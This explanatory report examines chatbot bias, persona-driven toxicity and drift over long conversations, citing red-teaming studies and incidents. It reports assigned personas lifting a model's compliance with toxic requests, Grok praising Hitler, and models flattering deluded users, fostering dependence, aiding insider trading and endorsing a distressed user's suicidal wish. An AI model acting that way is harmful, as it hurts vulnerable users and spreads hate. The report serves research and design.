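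Eight post-trained models were tested on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and stereotyped associations appeared throughout. In a second test, which asked for decisions, GPT-4, for example, was more likely to suggest people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with white-sounding names for supervisory posts. The same models do well on standard bias benchmarks.

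A serious objection to both studies is that such tests may not predict how an assistant behaves in use. Psychologists have argued for years about how well the Implicit Association Test predicts human behaviour, and the versions for language models are in some ways more artificial. Nobody in a normal conversation would ask a model to put a person's name beside "wedding", and courts don't convict people on the basis of a tweet. Bai and colleagues partly answer the objection by showing that their association scores help predict the model's choices in a decision test, but those decisions are invented too. They also deliberately asked the model to choose between two people, because psychological research suggests that comparisons reveal more bias than separate judgements do.

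Evidence from ordinary requests is more reassuring. In *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI changed only the user's name in real requests and had a language model look for patterns in the replies. Overall quality did not vary with the gender or race suggested by the name. Fewer than 1% of the differences between replies reflected a harmful stereotype. When asked for "ECE" project ideas, one older model suggested early childhood education projects to a user named Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to one named William.

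OpenAI's study is limited because the company tested its own product and because a first name is a much weaker signal than several paragraphs in a dialect. But the results are compatible, since an assistant that gives most users equally good recipes can still favour one group when asked to choose between applicants. Designers of a sleep coach have some reason to worry about this, and designers of a tool that screens job applications have much more, particularly if applicants write to it in their own words. GPT-4 and its contemporaries are now old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

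Companies have recently given more attention to political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether six models treat opposing political views with equal depth and engagement. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic trains Claude towards the same idea of even-handedness that it tests for, which should help Claude's score, although Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher. A good score on this test is not evidence that a model is free of dialect or gender bias.

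### What a persona can bring back

In *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when an assistant is told in the system prompt to speak as somebody else. They used the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT.

They gave it 90 personas, one at a time, and told it to speak exactly like the person, copying their style and choice of words. The personas were 69 historical and public figures, 12 ordinary names from six countries, and nine bare descriptions such as "a bad person". They asked each persona to say something bad about more than 100 subjects, including countries, religions, professions and sexual orientations. They sampled five replies each time and kept the highest Perspective score. They also measured how often the model answered a request for toxic content instead of declining, and had each persona complete 2,000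 of Gehman's web openings.

| Persona | Toxicity when asked about a subject | Share of toxic requests answered | Toxicity when completing web openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |

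Giving the model a persona changed how often it answered toxic requests, as well as its wording. Even with the persona "a normal person", it answered almost three times as many as it did with no persona. One plausible reason is that post-training had taught the model to decline when playing a helpful AI assistant, and normal people in the training text don't refuse requests by saying they are AI language models.

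The scores are worse than they would be in everyday use, because the requests were hostile and each score is the worst of five. With the neutral request "Say something about", average toxicity across the personas was 0.17, compared with 0.28 for "Say something bad about". Even so, more than 8% of replies to the neutral request scored above 0.5. The dictator personas were also much less toxic when completing the openings of web texts than when asked for their opinion of a country.

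Toxic replies are a problem even when the system prompt tells the model to be a bad person. The model is in one sense doing as it was told, but users don't normally see that prompt. Some of the personas were also ones a designer might choose for fun. Telling the model to play the boxer Muhammad Ali roughly tripled its toxicity. Playing Steve Jobs, it called the European Union "a bureaucratic nightmare that sucks the life out of its member states".

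What the model associated with a person seems to have affected toxicity a good deal. Deshpande and colleagues asked an earlier OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and its answers correlated with the toxicity of the replies at 0.7. Among male politicians, toxicity ranged from 0.13 for Nelson Mandela to 0.35 for Richard Nixon. A designer who names a real person to get a blunt or funny tone also gets whatever else the model associates with that name, including things the designer has never considered.

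Toxicity varied by target group, in a pattern that surprised the researchers. Replies about Northern Europeans averaged 0.29 for toxicity, and replies about Africans 0.10. Replies about men and non-binary people were more toxic than replies about women. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that human feedback had protected some groups more than others, though they did not test this. Their explanation would fit the findings on dialect, since in both cases training would work best on the hostility that raters watch for.

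These figures are too old to serve as rates for a 2026 assistant, but the mechanism probably still matters. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked Zephyr-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, to make its text less toxic. Toxicity fell, then levelled off within six rounds on average. They also tracked how closely the model's internal activity matched a pattern associated with non-toxic text. When they inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activity immediately moved towards the toxic end, even though every earlier instruction had been moral.

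Zephyr-7B is far smaller than a commercial assistant and has had much less safety training, so this is only modest support. Current assistants are also very good at following the system prompt when a user tries to override it, and OpenAI reports a 99.99% success rate for GPT-6 Astra in its tests of this. But those tests measure whether the model follows the designer's instructions over the user's. If the designer's instructions are the problem, a model that follows them faithfully could make matters worse.

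### Grok in July 2025

That is roughly what happened to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which answers users publicly on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and, as NPR reported, called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised four days later and published an explanation. According to the company, a software update had added a set of old, discarded instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for about 16 hours. The language model itself had not changed. xAI said it had experimented with the prompt to find which lines were responsible. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of the post it was answering and to reflect them in its reply. A third asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

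None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and a designer could easily write something similar for a bot that is supposed to be pleasant to talk to. The line about tone was especially harmful because Grok's context included the posts it was answering, so following the instruction meant matching the tone of hateful posts too. xAI acknowledged that this had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Grok had post-training to counteract the habit of agreeing with abusive messages, which BlenderBot had learned from Reddit, but its prompt then called for the same behavior.

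xAI suspended Grok's text replies on X the same day and began deleting the posts. It later removed the old instructions and reorganised the software that had inserted them. There was a further change that makes the cause less certain. *The Verge* had reported, the day before the outburst, that xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line too, although its explanation blamed the discarded instructions. Outsiders could not rerun the experiments, so the relative importance of the different lines rests on xAI's word.

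Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter chatbot released in March 2016, failed for a different reason. It learned from its users after release, and some of them set out to teach it racist abuse. Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

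## Why does a conversation move away from what its designer intended?

A conversation drifts mainly because the designer wrote only the beginning of the text that the model continues. The chatbot's own replies, the user's messages and any early misunderstanding all influence the next reply. The instructions also seem to lose influence as more text follows them, although the evidence on how that happens is weaker. The replies that result are usually dull or unhelpful, and only occasionally toxic.

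### What ordinary drift looks like

Wei and colleagues built their chatbots on a 2022 version of GPT-3 to interview people about the previous day's sleep, meals, work or exercise. Each prompt gave the model a job, such as sleep expert, and a list of facts to collect, but no example dialogues. Forty-eight people held 374 conversations with the chatbots.

The chatbots collected 79% of the intended information. They obtained the first item on the list in about 90% of conversations, but missed the last item in around 40% of conversations about sleep and about work. They missed the last item for food, how people felt after eating, less often because they often asked about it after each meal.

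Follow-up questions probably explain some of the loss. Conversations with more questions about side details, such as what a participant had put on their toast, collected less of the information on the list. The designer's own wording could encourage this. When the prompt described the list in ordinary sentences, chatbots collected 83% of the information without a line asking them to show empathy and engage the customer, and 72% with it. There was no such fall when the prompt set out the list as a form.

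The researchers marked 6.7% of the chatbots' turns as faulty, and more than half of those were repetitions. In other faulty turns, a chatbot described the user in the third person, as if writing notes, or wrote the user's answer itself. When one participant said they had skipped their workout, the chatbot praised skipping as good exercise for the heart.

Wei and colleagues saw no biased, harmful or dangerous message in any of the conversations. That judgement is slightly generous, because they also describe a chatbot recommending three Snickers bars a day to someone who claimed to want to gain 50 kilograms of fat, advice they admit could be dangerous. The participants also had hints about what to report and little reason to be hostile. Even if the researchers would have noticed every toxic reply, finding none in 3,916 chatbot turns is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,300.

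These chatbots produced 257 faulty turns and missed a fifth of the information, but they apparently didn't insult anyone, so a toxicity classifier would have detected almost none of these failures.

### The chatbot's earlier replies

A language model is good at continuing patterns, including those in its own replies. One of Wei's chatbots kept opening with "That's great" and then asking a question that began with "Can you" while a participant explained which software they needed to install. Each of these replies made the next one more likely to have the same form, because the model was continuing a conversation in which the chatbot talked that way.

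Some conversations got stuck in a loop, and one participant eventually wrote "please enough". Nearly half of the participants received at least one word-for-word repeat. Repetition accounted for about 40% of the 91 conversations that ended without a natural goodbye. Wei and colleagues believe that faulty replies left in the context led to more errors, but they did not test this by removing those replies.

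*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of that kind on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The researchers started with finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece. The tasks included writing code, solving maths problems and summarising documents. The researchers kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

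Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shorter text could have caused this gain, so in a smaller set of conversations the researchers also replaced each original reply with "Acknowledged" repeated to the same length. The score rose by 0.068 with the long version and 0.069 with the short one. The content of the earlier replies must therefore have mattered, not just their length.

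The average gain of 0.027 is small, but the results varied widely. The researchers took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the same task in a single message, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. Most replacements made no difference, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. This figure probably overstates the effect, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each. Some of these conversations would have gone better on a second run even without a replacement.

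These tasks had right answers or reference texts to score against, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about tone. But it shows that a current model's own words can change what it does later, and that a single unlucky reply can have much more effect than the others.

### When one offensive reply follows another

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, studied how offensive replies develop over a conversation. The chatbot was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, and the same underlying model, with a different prompt, played the user. There were four conditions:

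- The prompt told the simulated user to provoke the chatbot subtly into saying something toxic.
- The simulated user had the same prompt, but opened with a question from an earlier test of the chatbot.
- The prompt also contained two example dialogues in which a chatbot had given at least seven offensive replies.
- The simulated user had no hostile instructions, and its messages came from Gopher's own polite prompt.

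Each condition produced 4,000 dialogues with up to eight chatbot replies, although a quarter ended early. A classifier labeled each reply as offensive or not, using the conversation so far as context.

In all three provoked conditions, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. In all four conditions, including the polite one, the longer a run of offensive replies was, the more likely the next reply was to be offensive.

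If the replies were independent, an offensive reply would carry no information about the next one. With a 1% risk per reply, the chance of at least one offensive reply in eight would be

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

Suppose the first offensive reply raises the risk to 20% for every reply after it. The chance of at least one offensive reply is still 7.7%, because the risk doesn't change until the first one occurs. But if the chatbot's second reply is offensive, the chance of another among the remaining six is about 74%, compared with 6% if the replies were independent. Most conversations would have no offensive replies, but those that had one would often have more.

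The correlation Perez and colleagues found doesn't establish their conclusion that offensive replies "beget" more offensive replies, because some dialogues may be more provocative than others. Suppose one conversation in ten has a provocative user and a constant 30% risk of offence per reply, the others have a 0.5% risk, and no reply affects a later one. The overall risk is then about 3.5%, but immediately after an offensive reply it is about 26%, because that conversation is probably one of the provocative ones. After two in a row it is almost 30%. Longer runs of offensive replies could therefore predict more offence even if no reply caused another.

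But fixed differences between conversations cannot explain why offensive replies became more common over the turns. In the invented example, the average risk stays at 3.5% from the first reply to the last. In the real dialogues, the chatbot's own offensive replies are an obvious possible cause of the increase, but the simulated user was also responding to the conversation and may have become nastier. The calmer dialogues may also have ended earlier, leaving a more provocative set in the later turns.

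A better test, which Perez and colleagues did not run, would replace an offensive reply with a harmless one and continue from there with the same user messages. The chatbot's own replies probably contribute, since models readily continue patterns and the experiment with "Acknowledged" found an effect on other tasks. But these results do not measure how much they contribute.

The advice to stop an offensive dialogue as early as possible is sensible whether the main cause is the user or the chatbot's own offensive reply. Deleting that reply and letting the conversation continue helps much only if the reply was the cause. If the user is the main cause, the next reply will be nearly as risky as before.

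### The user's words

When a user tells a sleep-coaching chatbot "I'm hopeless", it can go wrong by imitating the user's gloomy style or by agreeing with the claim. Both can happen even when the user has no hostile intent.

The best evidence of imitation comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, one as the chatbot and one as the user. Each copy had a system prompt with its own instruction, which the other could not see. In one example, the chatbot was told to always reply in French, and the user was told to always be very happy.

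The researchers measured how well the chatbot was following its instruction at a given round by going back to that round and replacing the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. They wrote 100 instructions, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember, and averaged the scores over 200 conversations with random pairs of instructions.

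The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 followed its own instruction less and less over the eight rounds. It also began to follow the *user's* instruction. It had never read that instruction, only messages from a copy of itself that was following it, but these were enough to change its behaviour. GPT-3.5 kept to its instruction better, but its score still fell by 10%.

Two copies of one model may imitate each other more than a chatbot imitates a person, so these numbers are a poor guide to how quickly a real conversation drifts. The researchers also ran conversations in which the simulated user had no instruction, and concluded that a competing instruction did not cause the main drift. Imitation of the user therefore probably adds to the drift but does not fully explain it.

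*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that post-training rewards replies that users expect and like, and that longer interactions can increase sycophancy, the model's tendency to agree with the user. The paper suggests that this may pull a chatbot away from an unusual or socially awkward persona. A chatbot instructed to challenge the user's excuses might also stop doing so, since few people enjoy being challenged.

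There is also some evidence that chatbots drift towards a default style. Leins and colleagues cite an experiment in which models gradually stopped following a user's rules for their behavior and eventually returned to their usual style. Wei and colleagues saw something similar when their prompts described the chatbot as a helpful AI assistant. The conversations tended to digress, and the chatbot sounded like a customer service agent. Giving it a specific job reduced the problem.

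### The instructions' smaller share of the text

Wei and colleagues used prompts of only about 120 tokens, and the average conversation was between 212 and 322 words long, depending on the prompt. At a typical rate of four tokens to three words, the prompt made up roughly a fifth to a third of the text by the end. In a conversation of several thousand words, a prompt of that length would make up a few per cent.

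A small share of the text need not mean little influence, because a model does not treat all tokens equally. Whenever it writes a token, each of its attention heads gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to one. A head takes more information from tokens with larger weights. Li and colleagues measured the total weight on the system prompt,

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,n)

where t is the number of tokens so far, n is the number in the system prompt, and α(t,i) is the weight on token i. If a head spread its attention evenly, π(t) would be n/t. A 100-token prompt would then receive 50% of the attention after 200 tokens and 5% after 2,000, and the decline would be smooth.

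The measured weight on the system prompt stayed almost level while the chatbot was writing a reply, then dropped sharply after the user wrote something new and before the chatbot's next reply. The length of the text alone doesn't explain this pattern. The user's text seems to reduce the weight on the instructions more than the chatbot's own text does.

Li and colleagues offer a geometrical explanation. A language model represents each token as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Attention mixes these directions in positive proportions, so if the directions for the system prompt all lie within a narrow cone, any mixture of them does too. In a simplified network, the chatbot's replies therefore stay close to the instructions. The user's words can point in any direction, so they widen the cone, and the original instructions then occupy a smaller part of it. The proof leaves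 out some parts of a real network, and one of its results treats the user's tokens as random directions, which real messages are not.

The evidence that declining attention *causes* drift is fairly weak. The researchers plotted the decline for only one attention head in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, over 12 conversations, while their main measurements of drift come from the model with 70 billion weights. They acknowledge that they observed only that the decline and the drift happen together.

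The researchers also artificially increased the larger model's attention to its system prompt as it wrote. The model then followed its instructions better but did worse on a test of general knowledge. This makes it more plausible that attention matters. However, extra attention could strengthen an instruction regardless of what had weakened it, just as repeating the instruction can.

The model still has its instruction after it drifts. Leins and colleagues report from earlier experiments that models whose behaviour had drifted in open conversation could still give answers that fitted their persona when someone questioned them directly. The instruction still had an effect, but other text outweighed it when nobody was asking about the persona.

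### Early guesses that persist

A chatbot can also go wrong by settling on an answer too early. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared tasks given all at once with the same tasks given in pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies one fact per message. If the model calculates three hours because the user hasn't yet mentioned the melting, it later has to change its answer to five.

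The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Scores were on average 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. The rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept about 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message.

Models often proposed a full answer before they had all the facts, and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on that answer when they received the missing facts. They also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in the middle. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the experiment wrote longer replies than the others and did no better.

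The researchers also tried restating everything in a final message. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then all of them restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

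In both the second and last rows, the model gets everything it needs in a single message. The main difference is that in the last row a conversation comes before that message, which lowers GPT-4o's score by about 14 points. That conversation contains both the user's fragments and the model's premature answers, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the answers alone. It still fits well with what Li and colleagues found when they replaced a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged".

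Much of the drop in performance came from random variation between runs. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times with each model. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16% when the information came in pieces, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Even with the temperature set to zero, the gap was about 30 points, because the output still varies slightly and one different token early on can change the rest of the conversation. A designer therefore learns little from one good test conversation about how the next will go.

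In these experiments, the length of the conversation mattered less than whether later information should overturn an earlier answer. Scores dropped even when the task was split across only two messages. When the task was to translate a document two sentences at a time, the two models tested showed no clear drop, because a new sentence did not require them to change the earlier ones. If a sleep-coach chatbot has blamed the user's phone and is then told that there is a newborn in the house, it may well go on giving advice about phones.

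Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that scores drop because models misinterpret what users mean, not because they lack ability. They report that a method based on this idea greatly reduces the drop. The small fall in best-case scores supports their view, since it suggests the models could usually do the task. The two accounts are also more similar than they sound, because both involve a model misreading an incomplete request.

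Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse than their simulations, in which the user never gives up or strays from the task and eventually supplies every fact. But few real users reveal exactly one fact per message. All 15 models are now old, but the 2026 experiment found that newer ones can still do worse when a task arrives in pieces, though how much worse depends heavily on the model and the task. Neither experiment measured whether a chatbot kept its tone or its role. An early wrong guess about the kind of conversation a user wants could plausibly persist in the same way, but this extrapolates from tasks such as maths and coding.

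## How much do current chatbots drift, and in which conversations?

Chatbots seem to drift little while a conversation stays on practical tasks, and much more when it turns to the user's distress or the chatbot's own nature. The evidence for this comes from mid-sized open models talking to simulated users. One broad test covers how commercial models talk about themselves after long coding sessions, but there is much less evidence on how they treat an upset person an hour into a conversation. Companies have acknowledged problems in long conversations without publishing how often they occur.

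### Locating the assistant inside the network

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in a model's internal activity as well as its words. They studied three post-trained open models, Gemma 2 (27 billion weights), Qwen 3 (32 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). At each token, a model's activity at a given layer is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. Lu and colleagues wanted to know where that point lies when the model responds in its usual character, and where it moves when the model plays a different one.

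They had each model play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers. One question asked how it views people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't. They averaged the activity over the remaining answers to get a "role vector", with separate vectors for full and partial role-play. They also asked the same questions without assigning a role, to get a vector for the default assistant.

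The axis is the difference between two averages:

axis = (average activity as the default assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

A reply's position is how far its activity lies along that direction. Suppose activity consisted of only two numbers, with the assistant averaging (5, 1) and the roles averaging (1, 1). The axis would run along the first number, because the averages differ only there. A reply at (3, 4) would be halfway between the two averages along the axis, and its second number wouldn't affect its position.

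A direction calculated this way could be meaningless, so the researchers checked it in two ways. First, they found the direction along which the role vectors varied most, without marking any of them as the assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers, and it was close to the axis they had calculated. The default assistant was almost at the consultant and reviewer end.

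They also pushed the models' activity along the axis. Qwen normally gave its real name even when a prompt told it to act as a debugger, but when pushed away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing the models toward the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to elicit them. Without the push, those prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time.

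The axis seems to exist partly before post-training. When the researchers pushed base models towards the assistant end, the models more often produced text that described their job as something like a therapist or consultant. Post-training apparently builds the assistant from examples of helpful people already in the pretraining text.

### Which conversations move the model

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had a larger commercial or open model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, each lasting up to 15 turns. The chatbot had no system prompt, so the experiment measured drift from the model's default assistant persona, not from a role that a designer had set.

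In coding and writing conversations, the chatbots moved slightly but stayed within their usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they finished much further from the assistant end. This happened with all three chatbots, regardless of which of three models played the user.

The user's latest message mattered most. A statistical model given only that message could account for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. Much of this drift may therefore be the chatbot responding to a conversation that has become more personal or strange, rather than a large build-up inside the model. The two are hard to separate because what the user writes also depends on the chatbot's earlier replies.

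Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models near the assistant end. Messages that revealed vulnerability, asked for writing in a particular voice, or accused the model of hiding behind its training moved them away from it. This suggests that a sleep-coaching chatbot is more likely to drift when a user says "I'm hopeless" than when a user asks about curtains.

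Drift can also reverse. In one example, the user's first message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen went along with it. Ordinary requests for explanations then gradually brought its activity back to the usual range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but when the user next asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs.

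### From drift to harmful replies

A chatbot can move away from the default assistant harmlessly, as when it writes a good ghost story, so Lu and colleagues tested whether position on the axis predicts harm. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each with 440 different harmful questions, one at a time.

The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate (the square of the correlation). Harmful answers very rarely followed replies near the assistant end. Further from that end, the rate depended much more on the role. For example, the angel and demon roles lay at a similar distance, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

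In that test, the distance came from a role prompt in a single exchange. The correlation therefore doesn't tell us how often a long talk about loneliness ends badly. Several longer conversations show that it can:

- A simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen began cautiously, but later dismissed the worries of the user's family and praised the user as a pioneer.
- Another simulated user described a traumatic experience and growing isolation. Qwen promised to be there forever and didn't encourage any other company.
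- Llama, talking to a simulated user in severe distress, missed clear signs of an emergency and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

When the researchers replayed such conversations but limited how far the model's activity could move from the assistant end, the replies were much safer. This suggests that the drift contributed to the harm. But the researchers had set out to find worrying conversations, so their examples don't show how common such conversations are.

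Many of the replies were also affectionate, and a toxicity classifier would probably miss a promise to stay with someone forever.

The three models were also much less capable than the best commercial ones, and none of them worked through a problem before answering. Current assistants have had more safety training and may behave better with the same users. Real people may be less persistent than a model told to play a troubled person, or they may return every night for months. The experiment doesn't show which difference matters more.

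### After hours of coding

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models, including commercial ones, and found a different kind of drift in coding conversations, which were thought to be stable. Ding, Yu and colleagues collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents, which are assistants that can edit files and run programs. Their main comparison used one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They copied its history at 12 points, put each copy into the context of 23 models from 10 organisations, and asked unrelated questions. Each question went to a fresh copy, so no answer could affect the next.

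The main questions were about the model itself, such as its favourite programming language and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer that said a model has no personal preferences scored 3, and one that simply chose Python scored 0. As a control, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length, divided into the same number of turns. The measure of drift was

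gap = (average score after filler) − (average score after the real session)

so a positive gap means that the real session made the model talk less like a cautious assistant. These are five of the results:

| Model | After filler | After the session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
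| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted its gap well. A gap near zero can mean that a model stayed cautious after the session, as Llama did, or that it already spoke freely about its preferences after filler, as Opus 4.1 did.

The shift was fairly specific. Answers to "Who are you?" and similar questions barely changed, and answers to simple factual questions did not change on 21 of the 22 models tested. Most designers wouldn't mind a chatbot that likes Python, but the real sessions also had practical effects. When asked for a single computer command with no introduction, four Claude models typically wrote between 1.5 and 10 times as much after real sessions as after filler. Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies stayed the same length when the requested format was stricter,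 such as a one-word answer.

The drift was mostly not gradual. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was already 0.68 after one step of the session. It appeared by step 5 with Haiku 4.5 and by step 25 with Sonnet 4.6. Over all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller towards the end than at the beginning. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had about the same effect as the real history. Almost any stretch of real work seems to make the models' manner more personal.

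That probably explains why shortening the history doesn't reliably help. Coding software often replaces older parts of a long session with a summary, a step known as compaction, but the summary still reads like coding work. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average, within the ±0.08 range the researchers had set in advance as no meaningful change. A short reminder of how the assistant should behave did largely restore the cautious style.

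There are two serious reservations about these figures. The first is that they depend on which judge does the scoring. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165 according to their main judge. It ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across five judges from different model families, so even the direction of the gap varied. The judges' scores did agree on which models had larger gaps.

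The second is that all 23 models received a transcript written by a Claude model, so the "earlier replies" in GPT-5-mini's context, for example, came from another model. The main comparison therefore measures how readily a model adopts another model's manner. It remains untested whether the models would change as much in conversations containing their own replies.

Newer models are not consistently steadier. In tests the researchers added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had an average gap of 1.20, larger than that of any model in the original comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.16 and GPT-6 averaged 0.01.

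### Two models in conversation

Drift also occurs when chatbots talk to each other with no person involved. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some pairs were copies of the same model, and others were different models.

The researchers converted every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and subtracted the average for the topic. Copies of the same model began each debate in much the same place as other models, then moved towards a region of their own. Measured as squared distances, the gap between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread among its own. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. They appeared again when the researchers gave the speakers neutral roles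 and when they repeated some of the debates.

Across the debates, the models' vocabulary shrank and their replies moved steadily further from the original topic. Copies of GPT-4o mini discussing medical marijuana ended up praising each other's commitment. Nemotron, an Nvidia model, repeated slogans about video games. Claude Haiku 4.5 talked more and more about the conversation itself and interrupted to point out that the two speakers were in a loop. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to gratitude to near-wordless symbols in over 90% of their conversations.

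When two different models talked, their final replies were on average about 24% closer together than when each talked to itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter.

When two models talk to each other, one thanks the other, the other returns the thanks, and each then has a longer pattern of thanks to continue. A conversation with a person is unlikely to go this way, because people usually want something, such as better sleep, and bring in facts that neither model could have produced. They also get bored and leave. Ko and Geiping had no human participants, so they did not measure the size of this difference.

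The result still matters for research on people's conversations, because much of that research uses a model as the user. A simulated user can also drift, and cause the chatbot to drift. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by using three different models as users and having a person check that the conversations looked natural.

Some of the drift in earlier simulations may have arisen because the software let models mix up who had said what. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had one model play a client with a detailed persona and another play its adviser. A common fault in such set-ups is echoing, in which one speaker gradually starts to mirror the other. Luo and Laban changed the software so that each model saw every message in the history labelled as its own or its partner's. The client's persona then drifted substantially less, and people who checked the conversations found no echoing.

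### What companies have said about real users

In February 2023, Microsoft gave an early account of drift in a product with many users, the Bing search chatbot it had just opened to the public in a limited preview. GeekWire reported that *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had found one conversation with it so unsettling that he couldn't sleep afterwards. Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the chatbot's first week, that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or give replies that didn't match the tone Microsoft had designed.

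Microsoft suggested two causes for Bing Chat's off-tone replies, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Both fit later experimental findings on early misunderstandings and imitation of the user. Microsoft also maintained that the replies took a lot of prompting, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft responds to ChatGPT Bing's first week of trial by fire*.

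Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft was testing two remedies, a way to restart conversations and a choice of tones. Soon afterwards, Microsoft limited sessions to five questions (Tech Wire Asia, *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?*). This limit avoids the problems of long conversations by ruling them out, which may suit a search engine but would work poorly for a sleep coach.

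In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. A company has little reason to invent such a fault in its own product, so the problem is very probably real, but the example doesn't show how often it happened.

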